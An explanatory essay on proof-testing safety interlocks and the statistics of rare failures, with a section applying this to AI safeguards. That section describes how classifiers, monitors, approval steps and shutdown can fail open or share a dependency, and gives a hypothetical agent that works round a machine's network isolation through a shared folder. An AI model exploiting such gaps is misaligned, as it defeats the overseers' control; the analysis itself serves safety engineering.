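# Testing Safety Interlocks Against Faults Nobody Foresaw

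## Safety interlocks and the faults their designers did not list

A safety interlock is a mechanism that blocks or stops a hazardous action, or starts a protective one, when a set condition arises. It can be a mechanical part, an electrical circuit, a computer program or a procedure that people follow. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists several uses of the word, including a switch that prevents equipment from operating while a hazard exists, and a protective response that begins when a process goes outside its limits. Microwave oven doors, lifts, boilers and nuclear reactors all have interlocks, and companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) models put comparable mechanisms around those models.

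Most interlocks rarely have to act. A lift can carry passengers for twenty years without once needing its emergency brake. Its good record is evidence that the ropes and motor are reliable, but hardly any evidence that the brake would work.

### A lift brake and a relief valve

If a lift car runs away downwards and exceeds its rated speed by 15 to 25 per cent, a speed-sensing device called a governor trips, and clamps under the car, known as safeties, grip the guide rails and stop it (Barkand, *Elevator Safety*, US Mine Safety and Health Administration). The clamps depend on several parts staying free of debris, corrosion, damage and misplaced lubricant (*Maintenance on New Equipment Designs*, Elevator World). A lift with rust in its safeties still runs normally, so technicians trip the mechanism on purpose, typically once a year with no load and every five years with a full load.

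A pressure relief valve protects a tank, pipe or boiler from bursting. A spring holds a disc against a seat. When the pressure underneath exceeds a set value, the disc lifts, fluid escapes, and the valve closes again. *Investigation of Adhesion Formation in New Stainless Steel Trim Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valves* (Bukowski, Gross and Goble, 2013) distinguishes two ways the valve can fail. It can leak at normal pressure, which the paper classes as a safe failure, or it can stick shut, which is dangerous. A healthy valve is also shut nearly all the time, so nobody can see the dangerous failure during normal operation.

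Engineers call a defect of this sort a latent fault because it stays hidden until a test or a demand reveals it. A demand is an occasion when the interlock must act, which AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* describes as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail". The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the interlock does not act when it must. Operators run proof tests to find latent faults before a demand occurs. For a relief valve, this means putting it on a stand and raising the pressure until it pops open.

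The Savannah River Site, a US government facility in South Carolina, tests its valves this way even when they are new. Bukowski and colleagues found signs that the disc had begun to stick to the seat in 46 per cent of 1,000 new valves with stainless steel seats and discs, mostly with no practical effect. Eight valves failed the test because they needed more than 1.3 times their set pressure to open. Four of those needed more than 1.5 times, the point at which industry practice counts a valve as failing to open. If someone had installed these valves untested, they would have given no protection from the first day. *Analysis of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data* (2018) also describes this danger.

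*Statistical Performance Evaluation of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Reliability Improvements* (Watson, Gross and Harris, 2015) reports 1,447 tests of used valves at the same site, with an average of 3.9 years between installation and test. Twenty-nine valves failed, and 15 of them, about one in a hundred of the whole group, were stuck shut. Corrosion was a recurring cause, for instance where a carbon steel washer touched a stainless steel stem. The difference between the new and used valves is not evidence of ageing, because the two groups contain different kinds of valve. The 15 stuck valves had come out of a working plant, where their condition would have made no difference until the pressure rose too far.

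### Spurious trips, shared causes and the design basis

An interlock can also act when it should not, which is called a spurious trip. Processing Magazine's *Glossary of Terms* attributes such shutdowns to "a safe failure", and the label fits a factory where an unwanted stop loses an afternoon's production. Designers reduce spurious trips through voting, in which the interlock acts when any two of three sensors agree. One faulty sensor can then neither stop the plant by itself nor prevent a necessary stop.

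Voting and backup channels work well as long as the channels fail independently. If each of two brakes fails independently once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000. If a contaminated batch of oil also disables both brakes once in 1,000 demands, the joint failure rate rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the oil causes nearly all of those failures. AIChE's *Common cause failure* defines the term as the failure of several components from the same cause. The cause may lie outside the system, and it may be the same event that created the need for protection, as when a flood disables the pump installed to remove floodwater.

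Sensor channels that look independent on a drawing can fail together because of a small detail, such as a shared power supply. *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction* (2009), by a task group of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, describes three sensor channels powered by two batteries. One battery has to feed two of the channels, so if it dies, the two-out-of-three logic may produce a false signal or be unable to produce any.

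The design basis, the written set of faults and conditions that a system must withstand, determines which of these troubles a designer has to deal with. *Beyond Design Basis*, from EPRI, a research institute of the electricity industry, describes a nuclear plant's design basis as what the owner has explicitly designed and licensed the plant to withstand. Anything rarer or more severe is beyond the design basis. *Beyond design-basis accidents*, a glossary entry from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, adds that such events are possible, but designers did not fully consider them because someone judged them too unlikely. A design basis is therefore partly a record of judgements about probability, and those judgements can be wrong.

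### Why no failure direction is always safe

A natural response to uncertainty is to design the interlock to fail safely. In most lifts, a spring applies the brake and electricity holds it off, so a power cut stops the car. Designers of reactor shutdown systems apply the same principle, so a loss of power produces the shutdown signal.

In software, a broken filter that lets everything through has failed open, and one that blocks everything has failed closed. (For a physical valve, the same words describe its position, so a relief valve that "fails open" releases pressure.) Failing closed is often the cautious choice, but which direction is harmless depends on what else is happening.

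The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives the example of power-operated relief valves on one common type of reactor. If they open when they aren't needed, cooling water escapes and the fail-safe device has itself caused an accident. The agency recommends that such valves stay as they are when control power is lost, and that the loss trigger an alarm with a separate power supply. The task group had in mind a 2006 event at Forsmark in Sweden, where a loss of power opened relief valves and slowed the refilling of the reactor. It also warned about power that weakens without failing completely. Engineers plan for a total loss of power, but it may be impossible to predict how the control system will respond to a weakened supply. One remedy is a supervisory circuit that treats an out-of-range supply as a total loss.

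Even a good remedy may introduce a latent fault. Barkand followed the installation of an extra lift brake that clamps the ropes using compressed air. Unlike a spring brake, it needs a stored supply to work, so a pressure switch monitors the air and sets the ordinary brake if the pressure falls. The installers added a one-way valve to keep the rope brake clamped if the air tank leaked. The valve prevented the original switch from detecting a loss of pressure in the tank, so they had to fit a second switch.

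Stopping can do harm too. In *AuthGuard-R*, a paper on robots that take their plans from language models, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) point out that an attacker could keep a robot stationary by feeding it false warnings. A robot that stops while carrying medicine can do harm, and so can a vehicle that stops on a public road, as driverless taxis did during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

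### Four ways a fault can be unanticipated

An external fault is a disturbance that starts outside the protected system, such as a grid failure, a flood or the loss of a service the system uses. Designers can fail to anticipate an external fault in four ways. Suppose a hospital has a diesel generator that must start when the mains supply fails.

Smoke from a distant wildfire clogs the generator's air filters, a fault nobody listed because no one in the town had ever thought about smoke.

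The designers listed a milder version of the fault. They raised the generator half a metre above the ground to keep it clear of floods, but the water reaches a metre.

The designers listed each fault separately, but two faults can occur together. For example, a hospital may have one plan for a power cut and another for a blocked access road. If a storm causes both, the lorry carrying generator fuel cannot reach the hospital.

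The designers listed the fault, but for a different state of the system. For example, they planned for the mains to fail while the generator was working, and it fails while mechanics have the generator in pieces. AIChE calls a state like this an enabling condition, meaning a state or operating phase that does not cause the accident but must be present for it to happen.

The distinction between these matters because fixing one does little to fix another. A test with deeper water would have revealed the hospital's weakness to floods, but not any problem with smoke. Combinations of faults are a known gap even in heavily regulated industries. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency observed in 2009 that conventional design analysis stopped at single failures, and that no regulation then in force explicitly required evaluating how reactor control and accident systems fail beyond that.

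Real cases do not always fit a single type. The safeties under a lift car cannot grip on the way up, and for a long time American rules required no other device that could stop a rising car. A counterweight usually balances the car plus about 45 per cent of its rated load. With a lighter load, the counterweight is heavier than the car, and if the machine's brake fails the car accelerates upwards. Barkand cites an estimate that the counterweight is the heavier side on 90 per cent of lift journeys, and counts at least 18 cars that struck the structure overhead in one five-year period. The fault could be described as an upward runaway that nobody had listed, or as a brake failure that the rules provided for only when the car was heavy. Barkand blames the approach of the 1920s code, which described the devices then available and left out the hazards they were for. Canada's code, from April 1990,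 named the component failures and the hazards, and left designers free to choose the device.

### The safeguards around AI models

An AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, turns an input into text or instructions. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, files or accounts that let it take actions. An AI safety layer is a safeguard around the model, separate from what the model learned in training. Five kinds are common, and each depends on something outside itself.

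| Safety layer | What it does | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Scores requests or answers, usually with a second model, and blocks those that look dangerous | Servers of its own, and a connection fast enough for the main model to wait for the score |
| Monitor | Checks the record of an agent's actions and raises an alarm or halts the agent | A complete and timely record, and a person or program to receive the alarm |
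| Network isolation | Confines an agent to a set of permitted machines and addresses | Correctly configured network equipment, and safe behaviour from every permitted service |
| Human approval | Holds certain actions until a person agrees | Available staff, a working message channel, and enough time to read the request |
| Shutdown | Stops the model's processes or withdraws its access | Power and a network route to the machines, a valid login, and knowledge of where every copy runs |

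Each of these can also fail open or closed. If a programmer lets a request continue when a classifier does not return a result within two seconds, perhaps only to spare users a delay, the classifier fails open, and the programmer may not have thought of this as a safety decision. A monitor that receives no records raises no alarms, and its screen looks the same as on a quiet day. Human approval normally fails closed, because nothing happens without a reply, unless someone has added a time limit after which silence counts as consent. A shutdown command is like the compressed-air brake because it needs a working supply to act. An operator could instead give the agent a permission that expires every few minutes unless a separate service renews it. That is closer to the spring brake, and a fault in the renewal service halts every agent at once.

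These layers may also share a dependency. If the approval page, the monitor's dashboard and the shutdown command all rely on one login service, an outage of that service disables all three. An agent that had already logged in could keep working during the outage.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered safeguard of this kind for robots. It sits outside the agent and combines permission checks, policy checks, monitoring, a procedure for undoing actions, and human override. Across 1,000 simulated trials, it intercepted about 96 per cent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, the robot still continued unsafely in about 22 per cent of cases, compared with all of them without the safeguard. These figures are useful for comparing designs, but the disturbances came from the researchers' own simulation, so the results concern faults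 that somebody had listed.

### Accidents and searches

The faults discussed so far have been accidental. An attacker looks for weaknesses, so the same failure rate offers less protection. Suppose a filter wrongly passes one harmful request in 10,000. If harmful requests arrive accidentally and at random, the filter stops nearly all of them. But an attacker who submits 10,000 independent variations, without knowing which might work, has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the filter treats identical requests alike, any request that gets through will work every time it is repeated.

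Chepuri and Srivastava treat deliberate attacks and accidental errors separately. Their safeguard checks each robot action against a mission that the operator has digitally signed, and they can prove that forging the signature is practically impossible for an efficient attacker. The proof does not cover accidental errors, such as a camera confusing two rooms or an ordinary software bug, so the rates of those errors have to be measured. A low rate of accidental errors also gives no assurance against someone who is trying to cause an error.

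The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a cyber-attack as a malicious act, intended to steal, alter, block or destroy something. An AI agent can search for a way in or out much as an attacker does, without malice from anyone. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to install a program on an isolated machine, and the download fails. The agent tries a second address, then an old connection setting it finds in a file, then a shared folder on a machine with internet access. The folder works. While carrying out an ordinary instruction, the agent has tested the machine's isolation much as an intruder would.

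An agent of this sort also makes accidental faults more dangerous. If a power cut leaves a filter open for ten minutes, a random hazard causes harm only if it happens to occur in those ten minutes, but an agent that retries a blocked action every few seconds will almost certainly try it during that time. The people who rely on the filter cannot be reassured by years without trouble, or by a list of faults that may omit the one that occurs. They need a way to tell, before a crisis, whether such a mechanism will work.

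## What testing can prove, in theory

The obvious way to test an interlock is to trigger it many times and count the failures. Probability theory limits what anyone can conclude from that count, even if it is zero.

### Counting successes

Suppose an engineer triggers a relief valve n times and it opens every time. If its probability of failure on demand is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

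p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After ten successes, the failure probability could still be as high as 26 per cent, and after a hundred, about 3 per cent. A claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands needs about 30,000 successes, or 46,000 for 99 per cent confidence. If a valve fails once during the tests, the same claim needs about 47,000 trials at 95 per cent confidence.

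The 95 per cent means that if the true failure probability were above the limit, fewer than one in twenty test campaigns of that length would finish without a failure. It is not the chance that this particular valve is good enough, which also depends on what the engineer knew about the valve beforehand.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figures as guidance on IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The strictest bands in the paper are a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for a function that acts on demand, and less than one failure per 100 million hours for equipment that works continuously. Supporting the claim for continuous equipment takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single machine.

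### Tests that resemble real demands

The 3/n limit holds only if the test demands resemble the real ones in kind and in proportion. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, and they explain why similar distributions are not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. In that mode the software returns data for a technician and stops performing its safety function. Suppliers usually leave maintenance sessions out of their operating records because they don't consider them ordinary use. A customer's inputs might match those records except for an occasional combination that switches on maintenance mode, and the software would fail each time that combination occurred.

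They also describe a program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The program had no use for location data, and the developer had tried to avoid depending on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Without the jammer, no number of tests would have revealed the dependence.

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, adds that somebody must detect every failure, including those that another failure hides. Each trial's outcome must also be independent of earlier trials. Much ordinary software breaks this rule because it accumulates a history while it runs. Ladkin doubts that even 100 million hours of clean logs could qualify an operating system, because it has probably never received the same full sequence of inputs twice. Protective systems suit the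 method better because many of them wait in a fixed starting state, react to a short series of readings and then reset, so one demand does not affect the next.

The need for realistic demands is harder to satisfy, because the most dangerous ones may be those nobody thought to include. Take an invented generator that has started in 30,000 simulated power cuts. Its owner can claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for power cuts. But if one real demand in a hundred comes with a flood, and the generator never starts in a flood, the overall failure probability is about 1 in 100. Another million dry tests would not change that. If u is the fraction of real demands that differ from anything in the tests, the overall probability of failure is

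(1 − u) × (failure rate for tested kinds) + u × (failure rate for untested kinds).

More tests of the same kinds give information about the first part of this sum and none about the second.

### Equipment that must almost never fail

Two papers published in 1993 showed what these limits mean for software that must be extremely reliable. Software does not wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes that are present from the start.

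In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

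Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli examined data from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If the improvement continued at the same pace, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running time.

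Testing finds the faults that often cause failures first, so those that remain tend to cause failures rarely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. They also analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the system's estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

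Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer can infer from a period with no failures at all. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who starts with no opinion about what it is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for ten years without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another ten, a 91 per cent chance of lasting one more year, and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another hundred. An observer must see a system run for a billion hours without failure before it has an even chance of running for a billion more.

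An observer with a stronger initial belief can reach a stronger conclusion, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief. In one example, someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds that the system will survive a million hours has to believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts. A good record with similar products helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same reasoning leaves about a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will fall short.

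Interlocks have one advantage in testing, because they act rarely and a tester can often simulate demands quickly. Butler and Finelli's aviation program handles ten inputs a second, so it has 360,000 opportunities to fail in a ten-hour flight. They calculate that if a program receives one input a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard would take only 16 days. They put little weight on this result because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and because the tester must check every answer. But at a tenth of a second per test, a tester could put a shutdown program that acts once a year through 30,000 simulated demands in under an hour.

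In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long test campaigns feasible. The doubt is then whether people can trust the simulator and the method for deciding which answers are correct. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that nobody can ever support a claim better than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. They were nevertheless discouraged that the proposed design for a new British reactor required a protection system that failed no more than once in a billion demands. Twenty years earlier, the figure for the Sizewell B reactor had been once in ten million.

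Some engineers conclude that such numbers are worthless for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who prefer good engineering practice to numbers still have to show that one practice leads to fewer accidents than another, which is a claim about probability. Their argument supports using numbers to express doubt, but not quoting a figure of one in a billion that nobody can check.

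### Estimating the chance of a new kind of fault

The fraction u, the share of real demands unlike anything in the tests, may seem impossible to estimate because it concerns things that have not happened yet. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a partial answer while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next fault is of a new kind ≈ (kinds that have appeared exactly once) ÷ (all faults recorded).

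If one entry is removed from the record, the fault it describes would have been a surprise only when no other entry of the same kind remains. This is true of exactly those entries whose kind appears once, so their share of the record estimates how often surprises occur.

In an invented example, a hospital has logged 200 disturbances to its power supply. Most are familiar, such as lightning strikes, but 14 kinds appear only once, including a squirrel in a switch box and a lorry hitting a pylon. The chance that the next disturbance is of a new kind is about 14/200, or 7 per cent. If the backup generator always works for familiar kinds and fails for half of the new ones, it will fail in about 3.5 per cent of disturbances, however many times technicians test it against lightning.

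The designers may have foreseen a new kind of fault, such as a lorry hitting a pylon, before it ever happened. If 5 of the 14 kinds seen only once were missing from the original design basis, the chance that the next disturbance is both new and missing from the design basis is about 5 in 200, or 2.5 per cent.

The estimate also depends on how the hospital classifies faults. If it groups squirrels, birds and rats as "animals", the estimate may fall without any change to the wiring. For this purpose, two faults belong in the same class only if a test with one shows how the generator will respond to the other. Even with sensible classes, an estimate that depends on 14 events could easily be wrong by a few percentage points.

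Philip Koopman, who has worked on driverless-car safety for about 30 years, makes a closely related argument in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He warns that developers may never reach acceptable safety by driving the cars, waiting for failures and fixing them, because there is a "heavy tail" of rare events, so numerous that together they add up to a substantial risk.

How much risk testing removes depends on how many kinds of surprise share that risk, as two invented cities show. In Northport, a car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each once in a million miles. In Southport there are 100,000 kinds, each once in a billion miles, so both cities average one surprise every 10,000 miles. After ten million miles of testing in each city, developers have almost certainly met and fixed every kind in Northport, but only about 1,000 kinds in Southport, where 99 per cent of the original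 risk remains. The Good–Turing estimate would be much higher for Southport, because nearly every surprise in its log would be the only one of its kind.

Unusual combinations of familiar things add to the long tail of rare cases. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a portable one. The car should let the pedestrian cross and then go, but it must wait until the worker turns the sign. A car that has learned about people, poles and stop signs can still confuse the two situations. Koopman doubts that companies will solve the problem through training in the foreseeable future, so he wants cars to recognise surprises and ask a remote human for help. But machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident when they encounter something unfamiliar, which he sees as a weakness in this plan.

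The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future faults come from the same source as past ones, in the same proportions. Change undermines that assumption. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier driving experience. The estimate also fails against an adversary, because someone who has read the hospital's log can choose a fault that is missing from it. The 7 per cent figure does not measure how often that will happen.

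### Why backups do not simply multiply

Engineers can support a failure probability of 1 in 100 with 300 successful tests, and 1 in 10,000 with 30,000. They can instead multiply the probabilities of two 1-in-100 channels to reach 1 in 10,000, but only if the channels fail independently. A shared cause, such as the contaminated oil that affected both brakes, makes that calculation invalid.

Suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all channels together. The shared part of the failure probability is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and the independent part is 0.0095. To a close approximation, two channels both fail with probability

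0.0005 + 0.0095² ≈ 0.00059,

or about 5.9 in 10,000. Adding channels reduces only the independent part.

| Channels | All failures independent | 5 per cent of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 |

With four channels, assuming independence understates the risk by a factor of about 50,000. Halving the shared portion to 2.5 per cent would reduce the risk for a two-channel system to about 3.5 in 10,000, which is lower than any number of extra channels could achieve.

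Channels can fail together even when they have no part in common. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some demands are harder than others, so a demand that causes one channel to fail is more likely to cause the next to fail. Suppose 2 per cent of demands are hard, and each of two channels fails on half of those and on no others. Each channel then fails once in 100 demands overall. If neither channel affects the other, both fail on a quarter of the hard demands, or once in 200 demands overall. An external fault such as a flood could easily be a hard demand for every channel.

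Testing the channels separately does not reveal how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, testers could watch for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already shown that separately written programs can fail together far more often than independence predicts.

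Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using different versions of a program can give some increase in reliability over a single version. The size of the increase has to be estimated for each system and can't be calculated by multiplying the versions' separate failure rates.

Littlewood and John Rushby later found a case where a form of multiplication does work. They pair a complex channel with one so simple that it may contain no faults. The two can fail together only if the simple channel has a fault. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and reviewers put the chance that the simple one has any fault at 1 in 100, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands, provided the doubts about those two figures are unrelated. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the calculation as pure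 arithmetic, because the form of the system determines the formula. The wider theory starts from confidence that software has no faults and derives a cautious prediction of how long it will run without failing. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed experiments to check this theory.

"Faultless" here means that the program does everything its specification requires. If the specification leaves out floods, a faultless program can still fail in one. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about mathematical proofs, which apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings but cannot show that the description matches the real world.

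Human backups can also fail together from a single cause. Koopman warns that a power cut could leave many driverless cars needing remote help at the same moment. Remote staff may be able to back up each car on an ordinary day, but they cannot help all of them at once.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Social scientists disagree about how far good organisation can overcome these limits. The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In some systems, parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect, which Perrow called interactive complexity. Some of these systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that where both conditions hold, small failures will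 eventually combine into an accident even if everyone works carefully. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are common.

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a control room indicator suggested that it had closed, because the indicator registered the command to the valve and not its position. Perrow concluded that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds parts and possible interactions. He also saw a conflict in managing such plants between the freedom operators need to deal with surprises and the strict central control that tight coupling calls for.

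The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found Perrow's account more convincing than its optimistic rival. One of his cases dates from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault that had been latent in the safety system until that night set off the wrong alarm, the one that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped the aircraft by driving onto the runway.

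Sagan later argued that redundancy can backfire for human as well as technical reasons. Guards may pay less attention because they expect a colleague to notice an intruder, and managers may take greater risks because they feel well protected. Adding guards also adds people who could help a thief from inside.

John Downer, a sociologist who studies aviation and nuclear power, argues that the difficulty lies in engineering knowledge itself. He uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident that happens because a reasonable belief behind a design turns out to be wrong. His main example is the Aloha Airlines flight that lost a large section of its roof in 1988. Engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to open a small flap and release the cabin pressure safely, but many tiny cracks joined together. Tests had not exposed the mistake because engineers base their tests on the same understanding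 as the design. Such an accident does not require complexity or tight coupling, and Downer thinks engineers can learn more from it than from the chance combinations Perrow describes.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, electricity supply and aircraft carriers, where organisations seemed to do better than Perrow's theory would predict. These organisations trained constantly, gave people overlapping duties and encouraged them to report mistakes. Authority also shifted with circumstances. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even a junior sailor on deck who sees a danger can halt flight operations. The Berkeley group regarded this as evidence that an organisation can combine central control with local freedom, which Perrow had thought impossible. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who worked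 with Roberts, described reliability as a "dynamic non-event", in which people continually make small corrections and the visible result is that nothing happens.

The two sides therefore interpret the same accident-free record differently. Perrow and Sagan can attribute it to luck that may not last. La Porte objected to Sagan's portrayal of La Porte's group as optimists who thought good organisation could eliminate accidents, because the group had set out to describe how certain organisations worked. Supporters of the high-reliability school also complain that Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because no accident-free period is long enough to count against it.

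Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the pessimists some support on rare disasters, since thirty years without one are weak evidence about the next thirty. But an aircraft carrier's crew handles many landings, and each is a chance to notice and correct errors. The case for high-reliability organisations is strongest where such practice is frequent. A reactor's emergency cooling system is almost never needed, so its operators have to get most of their practice and evidence from tests.

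## Routine tests compared with real emergencies

Refineries and chemical plants test their interlocks under IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 for companies that design and run industrial processes. Both standards divide interlocks that act on demand into four safety integrity levels by their average probability of failure on demand. The last column of the table applies to an interlock that has to act once every ten years.

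| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Average time between failures to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 years |

A company decides which level it needs, then chooses equipment and a test interval to reach it. Besides a good calculated figure, the standards require precautions against design mistakes and, in some cases, backup channels.

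### What a proof test includes

An interlock can stop the feed to a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. A transmitter measures the pressure, a small computer compares it with a limit, and a valve closes the feed pipe. IEC 61511 requires the operator to test all three parts following a written procedure, though not necessarily on the same day. In a thorough test, a technician connects a hand pump to the transmitter and raises the pressure until the valve closes. The technician times the valve, checks it for leaks and puts the interlock back into service.

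Many routine tests check only part of what the interlock must do in an emergency. Closing the valve stops production, so some plants do it only during a planned shutdown every few years. In between, they move the valve a short way, which shows that it can move but not that it would close tightly. A technician may also send the computer an electrical signal in place of a real pressure. That test would not detect a faulty transmitter or dirt blocking the narrow pipe that connects it to the reactor. Even a thorough test usually takes place with little or nothing flowing through the valve, but in an emergency the valve may have to close against a full flow.

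### The test interval and the faults a test misses

Let λ be the rate at which hidden dangerous faults appear, and T the time between tests. Immediately after a perfect test and any repairs, the interlock works. The chance that it has since developed a fault grows roughly in proportion to time and reaches λT just before the next test. A demand can arrive at any moment in between, so the average probability of failure on demand is half of that:

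average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2.

If λ is 2 in a million per hour, a hidden fault appears about once in 57 years. With a perfect test every year (8,760 hours), the formula gives about 0.0088, which is level 2.

Now suppose that the test reveals only a fraction C of the faults, and the rest remain until someone replaces the equipment after a time L. The formula becomes

CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2.

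If the test reveals 80 per cent of faults and the equipment stays in place for 20 years, the two parts are about 0.007 and 0.035. The total is 0.042, which is only level 1. If the interlock has to act once every ten years, the average time between failures falls from about 1,140 years to 240.

Testing more often hardly helps, because most of the 0.042 comes from faults that the test cannot reveal. Monthly testing reduces it only to 0.036. To return to level 2 with a yearly test, the test would have to reveal more than 99 per cent of faults. The figure of 80 per cent for the share of faults revealed is usually an estimate. An engineer lists the ways the equipment can fail and marks those that the test would reveal, so a kind of failure missing from the list does not lower the figure.

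### American diesel generators

Nuclear plants have emergency diesel generators that must start when the grid supply fails. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023), done for the NRC, covers 242 of them at American plants, using data from 1998 to 2022. The main group of 234 failed to start 282 times in 105,430 attempts, or about once in 370.

More than 95 per cent of demands are tests, so Ma checked whether data made up mostly of tests predict what happens in real power failures. Ma looked at unplanned demands between 2003 and 2022 in which the plant's safety equipment lost its normal supply and the diesel had to take over. The table compares the failures with the number expected from industry-average rates. Its last column applies the 95 per cent convention from the previous section to the same counts.

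| Task | Real demands | Failures | Expected failures | Industry-average rate | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 597 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.22% | 0.50% |
| Take the load and run for an hour | 347 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.33% | 1.4% |
| Keep running after the first hour | 5,346 hours | 4 | 6.3 | 0.12% per hour | 0.17% per hour |

The numbers of real failures are consistent with the industry averages, though slightly lower than expected in each row. This is the best evidence here that routine tests can predict performance in an emergency. But the sample is small, so the true rate of failure to start in an emergency could be twice the industry average, and the rate of failure to take the load could be four times the average.

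The real demands also lasted longer. Diesels that took the load in an unplanned demand ran for an average of about 15 hours after the first hour, compared with about two and a half hours in all other demands over the same period, nearly all of which were tests. There is therefore much less evidence about how diesels run on the second day of a long power failure than about whether they start.

Ma's figures cover the generator but exclude its room's ventilation, most of the cooling water system and the sequencer, a device that connects pumps and other equipment to the generator in a set order. A generator could run perfectly while a failed sequencer left the pumps without power. Industry averages can also conceal unreliable generators. Seven generators from two manufacturers had 63 failures in total, compared with about 21 expected from the averages.

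Outside the nuclear industry, *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, a study from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is less encouraging. It draws on two large sets of operating data and concludes that the usual reliability measures are inadequate for predicting how generators perform in a grid outage. It recommends additional measures, including the chance that a generator is available when the outage begins.

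### Faults that affect several generators

A plant with several diesel generators can usually survive the loss of one. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Lessons Learnt from Common-Cause Failure of Emergency Diesel Generators* (2018) therefore looks for causes that affect several at once. It uses the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), a database to which 11 countries contributed diesel records. The data cover 244 reactors and contain 224 events from 1977 to 2012. In 23 of these events, every generator in the group failed completely.

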